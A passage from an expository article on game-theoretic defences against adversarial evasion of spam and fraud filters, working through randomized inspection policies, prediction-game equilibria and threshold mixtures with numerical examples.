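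### The linear program

Li and Vorobeychik's second step is a very large linear program, which is a problem of minimizing or maximizing a weighted sum of variables under constraints on other weighted sums of those variables. The version below is a reconstruction from their description, with a simple form of payoff, and may differ from theirs in detail.

Each feature is either present or absent. Let $P(x)$ be the share of past mail with features $x$, and let $B$ be the share of mail that the defender can afford to inspect. An attacker who wants to send $x$ may send $x'$ instead, which preserves a fraction $s(x,x')$ of the message's value. An unaltered message keeps all of it, so $s(x,x)=1$. Inspection always exposes a malicious message. The defender chooses $q$ and $v$ to solve

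$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \sum_x P(x)\,p(x)\,v(x)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v(x)\ge s(x,x')\,[1-q(x')]\quad\text{for all }x,x'\\
& \sum_x P(x)\,q(x)\le B\\
& 0\le q(x)\le 1\quad\text{for all }x
\end{aligned}$$

The right-hand side of the first constraint is the attacker's expected payoff from sending $x'$, which is the value left in the message times the chance that nobody inspects it. Since $v(x)$ must be at least this large for every possible $x'$, and the defender wants it as small as possible, it equals the payoff from the attacker's best response. The objective sums these payoffs over all the messages that attackers want to send.

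This works because the game is zero-sum, which assumes that a fraudulent email that is half as persuasive does half the harm. If the two sides valued messages differently, as in Lisý and colleagues' game, the defender would also have to track which response the attacker picks, and one inequality per response would no longer be enough.

The budget constraint is based on mail as it was before attackers reacted to the policy, which is accurate enough when attacks are a small share of all mail.

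### Two features and a 10% budget

In this invented example, a company's staff receive fraudulent emails. The two features are a link to an unfamiliar site and a request for payment. Every attacker would like to send a message with both, which is worth 1 if nobody inspects it. The company can inspect 10% of its mail. The last column shows the solution of the linear program.

| Message contains | Share of mail | Value to the attacker | Probability of inspection |
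|---|---|---|---|
| Link and payment request | 5% | 1 | 9/17 (53%) |
| Link only | 15% | 0.8 | 7/17 (41%) |
| Payment request only | 20% | 0.5 | 1/17 (6%) |
| Neither | 60% | 0.2 | 0 |

To hold the attacker to a payoff of $v$, the company has to inspect each kind of message with a probability of at least $1-v/s$, where $s$ is its value to the attacker. It needn't inspect a kind whose value is already below $v$. The inspections use up the budget when

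$$0.05(1-v)+0.15\left(1-\tfrac{v}{0.8}\right)+0.2\left(1-\tfrac{v}{0.5}\right)=0.1$$

which gives $v=8/17$, or about 0.47. The attacker earns this much from any of the first three kinds of message and only 0.2 from the fourth.

A company that used a fixed rule with the same budget could inspect only the messages with both features, because each of the other kinds makes up more than 10% of mail. The attacker would drop the payment request and earn 0.8 every time.

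| Budget | Attacker's payoff, best fixed rule | Attacker's payoff, best random policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Random inspection has an advantage partly because there are only four kinds of message. A fixed rule must inspect all messages of a kind or none, so with a 10% budget it leaves half the budget unused. More features would divide the messages into more kinds, and a fixed rule could then use more of its budget. But with budgets of 5%, 20% and 40%, the fixed rule uses the whole budget and still does worse than random inspection.

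The result is less sensitive to inspection quality. If inspectors failed to recognize one fraudulent message in five, the best policy with a 10% budget would limit the attacker to about 0.51.

Vorobeychik and Li found that a defender with two classifiers should either choose between them with equal probability or always use the same one. That rule does not apply to the inspection probabilities, because the defender sets one for each kind of message and must stay within a budget.

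### Why the program is too large to solve directly

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible messages, and the program has a variable $q(x)$ for each. That is far fewer variables than there are fixed rules, whose number Dalvi and colleagues had found unmanageable, because any mixture of rules reduces to one probability per message. With 20 features there are about a million probabilities, and about a trillion ways to pair a message the attacker wants with one the attacker might send. A filter that checks for 500 words, like the one in Ke and colleagues' experiment, would need about $3\times10^{150}$ probabilities.

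The defender can shorten one side of the list by assuming that attackers want to send only the malicious messages in the training data. The other side stays the same length, because the attacker may respond with a message that nobody has ever seen.

### Writing the policy with fewer numbers

Li and Vorobeychik reduced the number of variables by writing the policy as a sum of parity functions. A parity function looks at a chosen set $S$ of features and equals $+1$ if an even number of them are present and $-1$ if an odd number are:

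$$\chi_S(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}x_i}$$

Any policy on $n$ binary features is a weighted sum of the $2^n$ parity functions. The weight of each one is the average of $q(x)\chi_S(x)$ over all possible messages. In the example, with the link as feature 1 and the payment request as feature 2, the optimal policy is

$$q(x)=0.250-0.221\,\chi_{\{1\}}(x)-0.044\,\chi_{\{2\}}(x)+0.015\,\chi_{\{1,2\}}(x)$$

For a message with only a link, $\chi_{\{1\}}$ and $\chi_{\{1,2\}}$ are $-1$ and $\chi_{\{2\}}$ is $+1$, so the sum is 0.41, as in the table.

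Written out in full, this replaces four probabilities with four weights, so it saves nothing unless some functions are left out. Simply deleting the last weight, even though it is tiny, would make the probability of inspecting a message with neither feature $-1.5\%$. The defender has to solve the program again using only the functions that remain.

Suppose the company keeps only the constant and the parity function for the link. The best policy is then

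$$q(x)=\tfrac14-\tfrac14\,\chi_{\{1\}}(x)$$

which means inspecting half of all messages that contain an unfamiliar link and nothing else. The attacker earns 0.50, compared with 0.47 under the full program and 0.80 under the fixed rule. Restoring the function for the payment request alone would not improve on this.

This form also makes the budget easy to calculate. The share of mail inspected is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the average of its parity function over past mail, which the defender can estimate from a sample. A fifth of the company's messages contain a link, so $\chi_{\{1\}}$ averages $0.8-0.2=0.6$, and the policy inspects $0.25-0.25\times0.6=10\%$ of mail.

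With 500 features, there are 125,251 parity functions of at most two features, few enough for a linear program to handle. This limit could exclude an important combination of three or four features. Li and Vorobeychik developed a method to estimate a small set of parity functions suited to the particular decision.

### Adding only the responses that matter

Even with fewer variables, the program has a constraint for every message the attacker could send. Li and Vorobeychik handled these with constraint generation. The defender solves the program with a few possible responses, finds the attacker's best response to the resulting policy, adds that response to the program if it gains the attacker more than the current solution allows, and solves again.

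In the example, the company can begin with an attacker who never alters the message, using all four parity functions.

| Round | Responses in the program | Attacker's payoff according to the program | Attacker's actual best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link and request | 0 | Link only, worth 0.80 |
| 2 | The above and link only | 0.42 | Request only, worth 0.50 |
| 3 | The above and request only | 0.47 | Nothing better than 0.47 |

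The company never has to add the message with neither feature. With hundreds of features, almost all possible messages are like that one, either too heavily rewritten or too likely to be inspected to be worth sending.

The result of the third round is optimal for the full program. Leaving out constraints can only make the defender's position look better than it is, so each round gives a lower bound on the attacker's payoff under the best policy. The current policy reaches that bound when no omitted response gives the attacker a higher payoff. The defender can also stop early and know how far the current policy could be from optimal. After the second round, the attacker can get 0.50 and no policy could bring this below 0.42, so further rounds could reduce the attacker's payoff by at most 0.08.

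Li and Vorobeychik had used the same technique for fixed classifiers in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), where they combined it with a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. They developed that approach further in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018). A fixed inspection rule would also require whole-number variables here, since each $q(x)$ would have to be 0 or 1. Programs with such variables are generally much harder to solve than linear ones, so randomizing makes the calculation easier as well as improving the result.

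The difficult part of each round is finding the attacker's best response. An attacker who can change up to three of 500 features has about 21 million options for each message, which a computer can check one by one. The number grows quickly as the attacker is allowed more changes. Vorobeychik notes that the 2014 method's final classifier is optimal if the attacker's response is calculated exactly. A defender who uses a quick approximate search may stop too soon and miss a disguise that a more patient attacker would find. Li and Vorobeychik describe the policies from their 2015 method as near-optimal, and the compact set of parity functions is one reason to expect them to fall slightly short of the optimum.

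### When attackers don't adapt

Li and Vorobeychik report that the method was effective in extensive experiments. The detection lost by randomizing depends heavily on the budget and the mix of mail, and in the company's case it is large. If attackers keep sending messages with both features, the fixed rule catches all of them, while the random policy catches 53%. The random policy does worse overall unless at least 59% of attackers adapt.

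That is a much larger loss than Vorobeychik reports for the fixed classifier of 2014, which was considerably more robust than the alternatives and only slightly less accurate on unattacked data. But the company could avoid most of it. Messages with both features are rare, so the company could inspect all of them and a third of those with only a link, and still inspect exactly 10% of mail. This policy would catch every attacker who doesn't adapt, and the rest would earn 0.53. It is better than the fixed rule however many attackers adapt, and better than the original random policy unless more than 88% do.

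The program above misses this solution because it assumes that every attacker adapts. To correct this, the defender can add a term to the objective for the expected number of unaltered malicious messages that escape inspection, weighted by the share of attackers who don't adapt. The program remains linear with this term.

### What the defender has to know about attackers

To use the method, the defender needs to know what attackers want to send and how much they lose by sending something else. Vorobeychik suggests using the malicious messages in the training data to infer what attackers want to send, arguing that their choices reveal their preferences. This is reasonable for attacks that predate the filter. But spam collected from a mailbox that already had a filter may include messages that spammers had rewritten to get through, and the defender would then mistake the rewritten messages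 for the ones spammers most wanted to send.

The defender can learn little from those messages about the second, the loss of value from each alteration, and usually has to guess it. A common approach is to count the changed features, but replacing a word with a synonym changes two features, one for the word removed and one for the word added, and may not make the message any less valuable to the spammer. The 2014 method allowed for attackers who make such substitutions.

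Random inspection can lose most of its benefit if the company misjudges the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the company assumes that a payment request without a link is worth 0.5 to the attacker, when it is really worth 0.9. The company inspects only 6% of such messages, so the attacker switches to them and earns 0.85, slightly less than the 0.90 available under the fixed rule. A company that knew the true value could have kept the payoff to 0.65 with the same number of inspections. Roussillon and Loiseau later modelled this uncertainty in a game where the defender does not know the attacker's objective.

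## Drawing feature weights from a Gaussian distribution

In the games so far, a disguised message either gets past a filter or doesn't, and the defender's loss jumps when it does. Other work gives both players smooth loss functions, which make an equilibrium much easier to compute, even for filters with many weights, but also remove the defender's reason to randomize.

### A game with one equilibrium in pure strategies

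Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, studied a game in which a learner, who trains the filter, and an adversary move at the same time. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, corrected and extended this work. They argued that a Stackelberg game is usually too pessimistic, because email providers don't publish full descriptions of their defences. They also did not assume the game was zero-sum, because a fraudster's profit is not simply the provider's loss.

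The learner picks the weights $w$ of a linear filter. The other player stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not, and changes each training message $\hat x_i$ into $x_i$. This imitates how mail will change once the filter is in use. If all messages count equally, the costs are

$$C_{\text{learner}}=\frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(y_i\,w^{T}x_i\big)+\frac{\rho_l}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$C_{\text{sender}}=\frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(-w^{T}x_i\big)+\frac{\rho_s}{2n}\sum_i\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2$$

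where $y_i$ is $1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. In one version, $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to zero when $z$ is large and positive and grows almost in a straight line as $z$ becomes more negative. The learner pays for messages on the wrong side of the boundary, and the sender pays for messages that look like spam, whether or not they are. The last term in each cost penalizes large weights or large alterations.

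Each player's cost function is convex in that player's own choices. If those choices also come from bounded convex sets, a standard theorem guarantees at least one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Brückner and colleagues proved that there is only one if $\rho_l\rho_s\ge 1$ and the two losses have the same curvature, as they do here. The more easily senders can alter their mail, the more heavily the learner has to penalize large weights to satisfy this inequality.

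The 2009 uniqueness theorem for the equilibrium did not include this last condition, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. In the 2012 tests, the algorithms still reached the same equilibrium from different starting points when $\rho_l\rho_s$ was only a quarter of the required value. When it was much lower, some runs failed to converge or approached different equilibria.

### Why convex costs rule out mixing

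Brückner and Scheffer limited both players to pure strategies and left mixed ones for others to study. With these costs, the restriction makes no difference. Suppose the learner draws $w$ from some distribution with mean $\bar w$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average, so the expected loss is at least the loss of the fixed filter $\bar w$. The penalty on the weights is always larger, because

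$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w\rVert^2=\lVert\bar w\rVert^2+\sum_j\operatorname{Var}(w_j)$$

The learner would do better to use $\bar w$ every time, whatever the senders do, even if they randomize. The same reasoning applies to the senders, so every equilibrium is in pure strategies even if both players are free to mix.

The argument is less secure for senders than for the learner, whose weights can take any value. If a feature records whether a message contains a word, averaging a message that has the word with one that doesn't gives a value of one half, which no real message can have. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no features may not fit their assumptions.

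In the earlier example of two SpamAssassin-style weightings with a threshold of 5, the disguised message scores 2 or 6 when the learner draws a weighting at random, so the learner catches it half the time. The averaged filter always gives the message a score of 4 and never catches it.

The same filters can also be compared by hinge loss, the convex loss that support vector machines use. The loss on a spam message is 1 minus its margin above the threshold, or zero if the margin is more than 1. The random draw puts the message 3 below the threshold or 1 above it, for losses of 4 and 0 and an average of 2. The averaged filter puts it 1 below, which also gives a loss of 2. The two have the same average loss, although the random draw catches half the spam and the averaged filter catches none. A penalty on the squared weights then favors the averaged filter, whose squared weights add up to $4^2+4^2=32$,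 compared with $6^2+2^2=40$ for each of the original weightings.

Brückner and colleagues call the zero-one loss, which counts misclassifications, the obvious choice for the learner, but they replace it because it is neither convex nor smooth. The argument against mixed strategies depends on that replacement, and games that use the zero-one loss can require mixing.

### How the fixed equilibrium filters performed

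Brückner and colleagues tested their filters on four email collections. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and compared ordinary logistic regression with the equilibrium version. The test messages were either unaltered or altered as the equilibrium predicts. The table shows the F-measure, which is 1 for a perfect filter and combines the share of spam that the filter catches with the share of blocked messages that are spam.

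| Collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Equilibrium filter, unaltered mail | Equilibrium filter, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The equilibrium filter did better on altered mail in every collection. On the provider's mail, it gained 0.013 on altered messages and lost 0.033 on unaltered ones. The loss comes from preparing the filter for an attack that didn't happen, not from randomizing, since both filters are fixed.

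The model itself generated these attacks. A more realistic test used real mail that arrived after the training messages, divided into 20 successive periods for each collection, which gave 80 comparisons. The equilibrium version of the support vector machine was significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 of them and significantly worse in two. It was also better than the invariant support vector machine, a minimax method that trains against the most damaging change to a limited number of features, in 57 comparisons and worse in three. All the methods did about equally well on TREC 2007, where the mail covers only a few months.

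The advantage was greatest with small and medium-sized training sets and shrank as Brückner and colleagues added more messages, up to 3,200. Training took up to 150 times as long as training an ordinary filter. The learner needs a value for $\rho_s$, the senders' penalty for altering mail, but recent messages gave almost no information about it.

The model also lets honest senders change their mail, but they change very little at equilibrium. In the logistic version, on the provider's mail, each spam message gained about 23 words and lost 31, while each legitimate message gained and lost about one.

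Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 experiments show why they wanted a game that isn't zero-sum. They assumed that the provider eventually deletes blocked mail, so each message that gets through uses storage in proportion to its size, but the spammer doesn't care about storage. The equilibrium filter that accounted for this difference needed less storage than the other filters at almost any given share of legitimate mail delivered.

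### Letting both players randomize

Rota Bulò and colleagues extended the game to random strategies. They hoped that this would make the simulated attacker less extreme and so give a better balance between catching attacks and blocking legitimate mail. Their learner is a linear support vector machine, whose cost for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ is

$$\frac{\rho_l}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\sum_i\big[1-y_i(w^{T}x_i+b)\big]_+$$

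where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The attacker's cost is

$$\frac{\rho_d}{2}\sum_i\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2+\sum_i\big[1+y_i(w^{T}x_i+b)\big]_+$$

The second sum penalizes the attacker whenever the filter classifies a message correctly, whether or not the message is spam. Taken literally, this means the attacker also benefits when the filter blocks legitimate messages, unlike the senders in the earlier game, who want all their mail delivered.

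The learner draws each weight from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the attacker draws each feature of each message the same way. The players choose the means and variances of these distributions. Each weight varies independently around one central value, so the learner cannot split its choices evenly between two very different filters, as it can in the two-filter game.

An equilibrium exists if the means and variances are bounded, the expected costs are continuous, and each player's expected cost is convex in that player's own parameters, though a condition slightly weaker than convexity is enough. Convexity holds because a Gaussian weight equals its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard Gaussian random number. The weight is therefore linear in both parameters, and averaging a convex cost over the random number leaves it convex. The equilibrium may not be unique, because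 the learner's cost includes no penalty for a large $b$. Rota Bulò and colleagues could have guaranteed a unique equilibrium with stronger penalties, but they expected that to produce worse filters.

They looked for the equilibrium with the extragradient method, which Brückner and colleagues had also used. Each round has two steps:

- **Look ahead.** Both players work out which small change would lower their own cost, and the method makes a trial move in that direction.
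- **Move.** The method recalculates the directions at the trial point, returns to the starting point and moves in the new directions. If a move would take a parameter outside its bounds, the method uses the nearest allowed point.

The trial move helps keep the players from cycling around the equilibrium. In a game where one player picks $x$ to minimize $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximize it, the equilibrium is at zero. If each player moves by half the slope, they get 12% further from the equilibrium each round without the trial move and 10% closer with it.

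Rota Bulò and colleagues state that the conditions that guarantee an equilibrium exists also guarantee that this method converges. That seems too strong, because convexity in each player's own choices does not restrict how the two players' choices interact. Brückner and colleagues also saw some runs fail when the penalties were weak.

### Why both players choose the least noise allowed

Allowing the learner to randomize doesn't mean that it will. The formulas in the paper give the answer in a few steps.

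Let weight $j$ have mean $\mu_j$ and variance $v_j$, and let feature $j$ of message $i$ have mean $m_{ij}$ and variance $u_{ij}$. The hinge loss depends on $s_i=1-y_i(w^{T}x_i+b)$. The mean of $s_i$, written $M_i$, depends only on the means of the weights and features. Its variance is

$$V_i=\sum_j\big[v_j(u_{ij}+m_{ij}^2)+\mu_j^2u_{ij}\big]+v_b$$

where $v_b$ is the variance of $b$. Rota Bulò and colleagues treat $s_i$ as Gaussian, which is reasonable when a filter has many features. The expected hinge loss on the message is then

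$$h(M_i,V_i)=\sqrt{V_i}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{M_i}{\sqrt{V_i}}\right)+M_i\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{M_i}{\sqrt{V_i}}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. The slope of this loss with respect to the variance is always positive:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial V_i}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{V_i}}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{M_i}{\sqrt{V_i}}\right)>0$$

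The learner's whole expected cost is

$$\frac{\rho_l}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2+v_j)+\sum_i h(M_i,V_i)$$

Raising the variance of one weight changes this cost at the rate

$$\frac{\rho_l}{2}+\sum_i\frac{\partial h}{\partial V_i}\,(u_{ij}+m_{ij}^2)>0$$

Both terms penalize variance, so the learner does best with the smallest variance allowed for every weight, whatever means it chooses and whatever the attacker does. The constant $b$ has no penalty of its own, but a larger $v_b$ increases every $V_i$, so the learner minimizes $v_b$ too. Jensen's inequality gives the same answer for the exact expected cost, so the result doesn't depend on the Gaussian approximation.

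For the attacker, $M_i$ becomes the mean of $1+y_i(w^{T}x_i+b)$, while the variance $V_i$ stays the same. Raising the variance of one feature changes the attacker's cost at the rate

$$\frac{\rho_d}{2}+\frac{\partial h}{\partial V_i}\,(v_j+\mu_j^2)>0$$

The attacker therefore also wants as little noise as possible. The paper's formula for this slope puts $\rho_d$ on the second term instead of the first, apparently by mistake, but the slope is positive either way.

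In the experiments, Rota Bulò and colleagues let the variance of each weight range from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and that of each feature from $10^{-3}$ to $0.5$. At any equilibrium, both variances are at their minimums, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. The existence theorem requires bounds, but the lower bound could have been zero. Both players would then have chosen zero, and the game would have reduced to one without randomization. A positive minimum is convenient because calculating the slopes involves dividing by a standard deviation.

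A learner who counted missed messages could reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a disguise lowers a spam message's average score to 0.5 below the boundary. Without noise, the filter always misses it. If random weights give the score a standard deviation of 1, the filter misses it 69% of the time. Yet the expected hinge loss rises slightly, from 1.50 to 1.53, because the loss can't fall below zero, so high scores don't fully offset low ones. The noise would also make the filter block 31% of legitimate messages with the same average score.

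### What the forced noise does

With the minimum noise in the weights, the score of a message that contains 50 of the filter's words has a standard deviation of about 0.007. Rota Bulò and colleagues also capped the size of each mean weight at $W$, chosen from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1. Even with the lowest cap, this standard deviation is smaller than the effect of a single word with the largest mean weight allowed.

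The attacker's minimum noise could matter more, but only during training. It adds $10^{-3}\sum_j\mu_j^2$ to the variance $V_i$ of every message, which raises the expected loss on messages near the edge of the margin. The learner can limit this increase by shrinking the squared weights, which favours even weights. In the earlier example of ten suspicious words, the squares sum to 32.5 when one word carries most of the weight, but only 10 when all the weights are equal. An ordinary support vector machine already penalizes squared weights, so the noise strengthens an existing penalty.

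A fixed classifier can also produce this effect. *Linear Maximum Margin Classifier for Learning from Uncertain Data* (2015) describes a support vector machine that treats each training example as a Gaussian distribution and minimizes the expected hinge loss. The training accounts for random variation in the inputs but produces one fixed boundary.

### The TREC 2007 test

Rota Bulò and colleagues compared their filter with an ordinary support vector machine, Brückner and colleagues' equilibrium version and the invariant support vector machine. They used the same email collection as the 2008 experiment with random SpamAssassin weightings. Each filter checked which of 1,000 words an email contained. The training and validation sets had 1,000 emails each, drawn from the first 5,000, and the test set had about 2,000 from the next 5,000. They repeated the test five times and averaged the results.

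They measured how much spam each filter caught when it blocked 1% of legitimate mail, a high rate for a mail filter. The attacker knew the filter perfectly and could change a limited number of words. It removed the suspicious words with the largest weights and added the innocent words with the most negative weights.

Without an attack, all four filters caught nearly all the spam. As the attacker changed more words, the randomized game's filter and the invariant support vector machine caught about the same amount of spam, and more than the ordinary support vector machine. Brückner and colleagues' filter did no better than the ordinary one, although in their own tests it had clearly beaten the invariant one on real mail from a later period.

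In the test on malicious PDF files, each detector checked for 114 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the malicious code. The two robust detectors again did much better under attack, but they had a clearer drawback here, catching slightly less malware when there was no attack. This small loss doesn't measure the effect of randomizing either, because the comparison is with a different training method and not with the best fixed classifier from the same game.

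Rota Bulò and colleagues credit the result on spam to more even weights, which force an attacker to change more words. They also explain that training against an attacker shifts the boundary towards legitimate mail. That shift cannot explain this result, because the test sets each filter's boundary separately to hold false positives at 1%. For a fixed linear filter, only the relative sizes of the weights then matter.

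### Even weights without a random draw

The cap $W$ is a plausible reason for the even weights. Changing one word can move a message's score by at most $W$, so a spam message that scores 1 above the boundary needs at least 20 changes if $W$ is 0.05, but possibly only one if $W$ is 1. A low cap also forces the filter to spread its weights over many words to separate spam from legitimate mail by a useful margin. Rota Bulò and colleagues chose $W$ together with the other settings to get the best average detection across attacks of different strengths. This would favour a low cap if a low cap made the filter harder to evade.

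Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested a closely related idea without randomization in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. They penalized the largest weight in a support vector machine, which has much the same effect as capping it. They started from an earlier mathematical result that training against worst-case changes of limited size is equivalent to penalizing the weights. The learner should penalize the largest weight if the attacker is limited in the number of words they can change, and use the standard support vector machine penalty if the limit is on straight-line distance.

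Demontis and colleagues trained spam filters on 200 words from TREC 2007 and measured how well they performed as an attacker changed more words. Penalizing the largest weight produced the most robust classifier, both for spam and for malicious PDF files. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) used the same kind of penalty to detect Android malware and found that it outperformed earlier, less principled ways of evening out the weights.

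Their analysis also suggests why Brückner and colleagues' filter did poorly on TREC 2007. Its simulated senders are penalized by squared distance, so they prefer small changes to many features, whereas the attacker in the test made whole changes to a few words. Rota Bulò and colleagues' simulated attacker is also penalized by squared distance, so something else must have made their filter more robust. The filters also differ in the cap, the forced noise, the attackers' goals and the exact form of the loss, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

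### What it would take to test unpredictability

In the TREC 2007 test, the attacker chose the best alteration against the weight vector $w$ itself. The result cannot come from hiding the weights, because either $w$ was a random draw that the attacker saw, or it was the mean of the distribution and the filter was fixed. In the 2008 test with SpamAssassin, by contrast, the spammer knew only the possible weightings and their probabilities.

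To measure the value of unpredictability, an experimenter could train the distribution once and test it in three ways: with the mean weights, with random weights that the attacker sees, and with random weights that the attacker doesn't see. Comparing the last two would show what secrecy contributes. Comparing the first and third would show whether randomizing is better than using one fixed filter. Rota Bulò and colleagues left open how their filter's robustness relates to the use of probability distributions.

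A rough calculation suggests that keeping the drawn weights secret would add little protection unless the weights were very small. Suppose a spammer can usefully change any of 500 words, all with the same mean weight, and changes 20. A spammer who knows only the means has no reason to prefer one word to another, but one who sees the drawn weights can pick the 20 words with the largest. Those 20 changes move the score about a fifth further than 20 arbitrary ones if the mean weight is 0.01, the lowest cap, but only 2% further if it is 0.1. Setting the variance to the highest value allowed would increase that 2% to nearly 70%, but a learner who minimizes the costs in this game would never choose that variance.

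## Solving for the equilibrium over every possible classifier

Most of the games so far restrict the defender to one family of rules, such as linear filters or thresholds on a single detector. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender use any rule on a finite set of possible messages and worked out every Nash equilibrium. The defender can always play its equilibrium strategy by using a random threshold on how much a message is worth to the attacker.

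### What each side earns

An attacker who sends message $v$ earns a reward $R(v)$, and pays a fixed cost $c_d$ if the defender flags the message:

$$U_A=\begin{cases}R(v)-c_d&\text{if flagged}\\R(v)&\text{if not}\end{cases}$$

A share $p$ of senders are attackers. The rest are ordinary users, who send $v$ with probability $P_N(v)$ whatever the defender does. The defender loses what the attacker earns and also pays $c_{fa}$ for each ordinary message it flags. Per attacker, its payoff is

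$$U_D=-U_A-K\cdot\mathrm{FP},\qquad K=\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}$$

where FP is the share of ordinary messages that the defender flags.

The attacker keeps the reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption doesn't fit a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it. It better fits a malicious phone app, which earns advertising money until the store removes it. Detection costs the app's owner the income it would have earned afterwards.

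### Turning it into a zero-sum game

The penalty for false alarms keeps this game from being zero-sum, but it depends only on what the defender does. Adding $K\cdot\mathrm{FP}$ to the attacker's payoff therefore doesn't change which messages the attacker prefers. The new game is zero-sum and both players have the same best responses, so it has the same equilibria, which linear programming can find.

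The defender's equilibrium strategy therefore also minimizes the largest loss any attack could cause. As in any zero-sum game, the defender gains nothing by committing first, unlike in Lisý and colleagues' threshold game.

### Why detection rises in step with reward

As in the inspection problem, the payoffs depend only on the probability $\pi(v)$ that the defender flags each message, so the defender doesn't have to compare every possible classifier.

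Suppose ordinary users send every message at least occasionally. Flagging a message that attackers never send would only cause false alarms, so the defender flags only messages that attackers use. Attackers use several messages only if all of them pay the same amount, $G$. For each of these messages,

$$R(v)-c_d\,\pi(v)=G\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi(v)=\frac{R(v)-G}{c_d}$$

Each extra unit of reward therefore raises the probability of detection by $1/c_d$.

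The defender can produce these probabilities with threshold rules of the form "flag every message worth at least $t$ to the attacker". Let the possible rewards be $r_1<r_2<\dots$ in order. A message worth $r_i$ exceeds or meets every threshold that a message worth $r_{i-1}$ does, plus the threshold $r_i$ itself. The weight on that threshold must therefore equal the increase in detection probability:

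$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d}$$

Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by using only such rules. With $n$ different rewards, the defender needs at most $n+1$ of them, including one that never flags anything.

There may be far fewer distinct rewards than messages. For example, an attacker who has ten turns, and on each can hit one of two servers or neither, has 59,049 possible sequences. But if the reward depends only on the number of hits on each server, there are at most 66 distinct rewards.

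The attacker's mixture comes from the defender's indifference. If the defender flags a message only some of the time, flagging it must be worth exactly as much as letting it through:

$$p\,\alpha_v\,c_d=(1-p)\,c_{fa}\,P_N(v)$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the probability that an attacker sends $v$. Among messages that the defender sometimes flags, $\alpha_v$ is proportional to $P_N(v)$, so attackers copy the distribution of ordinary behaviour. They copy it only over the most rewarding messages, since the others yield a reward below $G$ even when the defender never flags them.

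Every such message therefore has the same odds of being an attack, $c_{fa}$ to $c_d$. A statistical filter looks for features that are more common in attacks than in ordinary mail, and no such features exist within this range. The defender flags the more valuable messages more often only to keep attackers from concentrating on them.

### Three messages and a detection cost of 5

In this example, three messages are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the attacker, and the penalty for detection is 5. Ordinary users send these messages 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and one sender in five is an attacker.

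If attackers use all three messages, the formula gives thresholds 2 and 3 a weight of $1/5$ each. The remaining $3/5$ can go to threshold 1, which flags everything, or to never flagging. The better choice depends on the penalty for a false alarm.

To lower the attacker's payoff by 1, the defender must raise the probability of detection by $1/5$ on every message that would otherwise give the attacker more. This is worthwhile if $K$ times the share of ordinary users who send those messages is less than 5. If only the messages worth 3 are affected, that share is 10%, so $K$ must be below 50 and the cost of a false alarm must be below 12.5. For messages worth 2 or 3, the share is 40% and the false-alarm cost must be below 3.125. For all three messages, it must be below 1.25.

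| Cost of a false alarm | Flag everything | Flag 2 and 3 | Flag 3 only | Never flag | Attacker's payoff | Ordinary messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 | −2 | 70% |
| 1.25 to 3.125 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| 3.125 to 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 80% | 2 | 2% |
| Above 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 0 |

At a boundary, the strategies on either side are equally good, and so is any mixture of them. The attacker accepts a payoff of −2 in the first row because it cannot stay out of the game in this example.

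At a false-alarm cost of 2, attackers send the first message 36% of the time, the second 48% and the third 16%. They send the second three times as often as the third, just as ordinary users do, and the first gets the remaining probability.

The best fixed rule at that cost is to flag only messages worth 3. It flags 10% of ordinary messages, the same as the mixture, but the attacker can send messages worth 2 and keep the full reward. Against the mixture, the attacker gets at most 1, so the defender's total loss falls from 2.8 to 1.8.

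The leftover weight can also fall on a threshold in the middle. If the detection cost were 1.5, the step rule would give threshold 3 a weight of $2/3$, leaving too little for threshold 2 to get $2/3$ as well. If the penalty for false alarms is low enough, the defender puts the remaining $1/3$ on threshold 2. Messages worth 3 are then always flagged but still give the attacker 1.5, the same as messages worth 2. The algorithm of Dritsoula and colleagues tries each possible starting threshold, puts the leftover weight either on that threshold or on never flagging, and keeps the solution with the highest payoff for the defender.

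### Limiting attacks more than catching them

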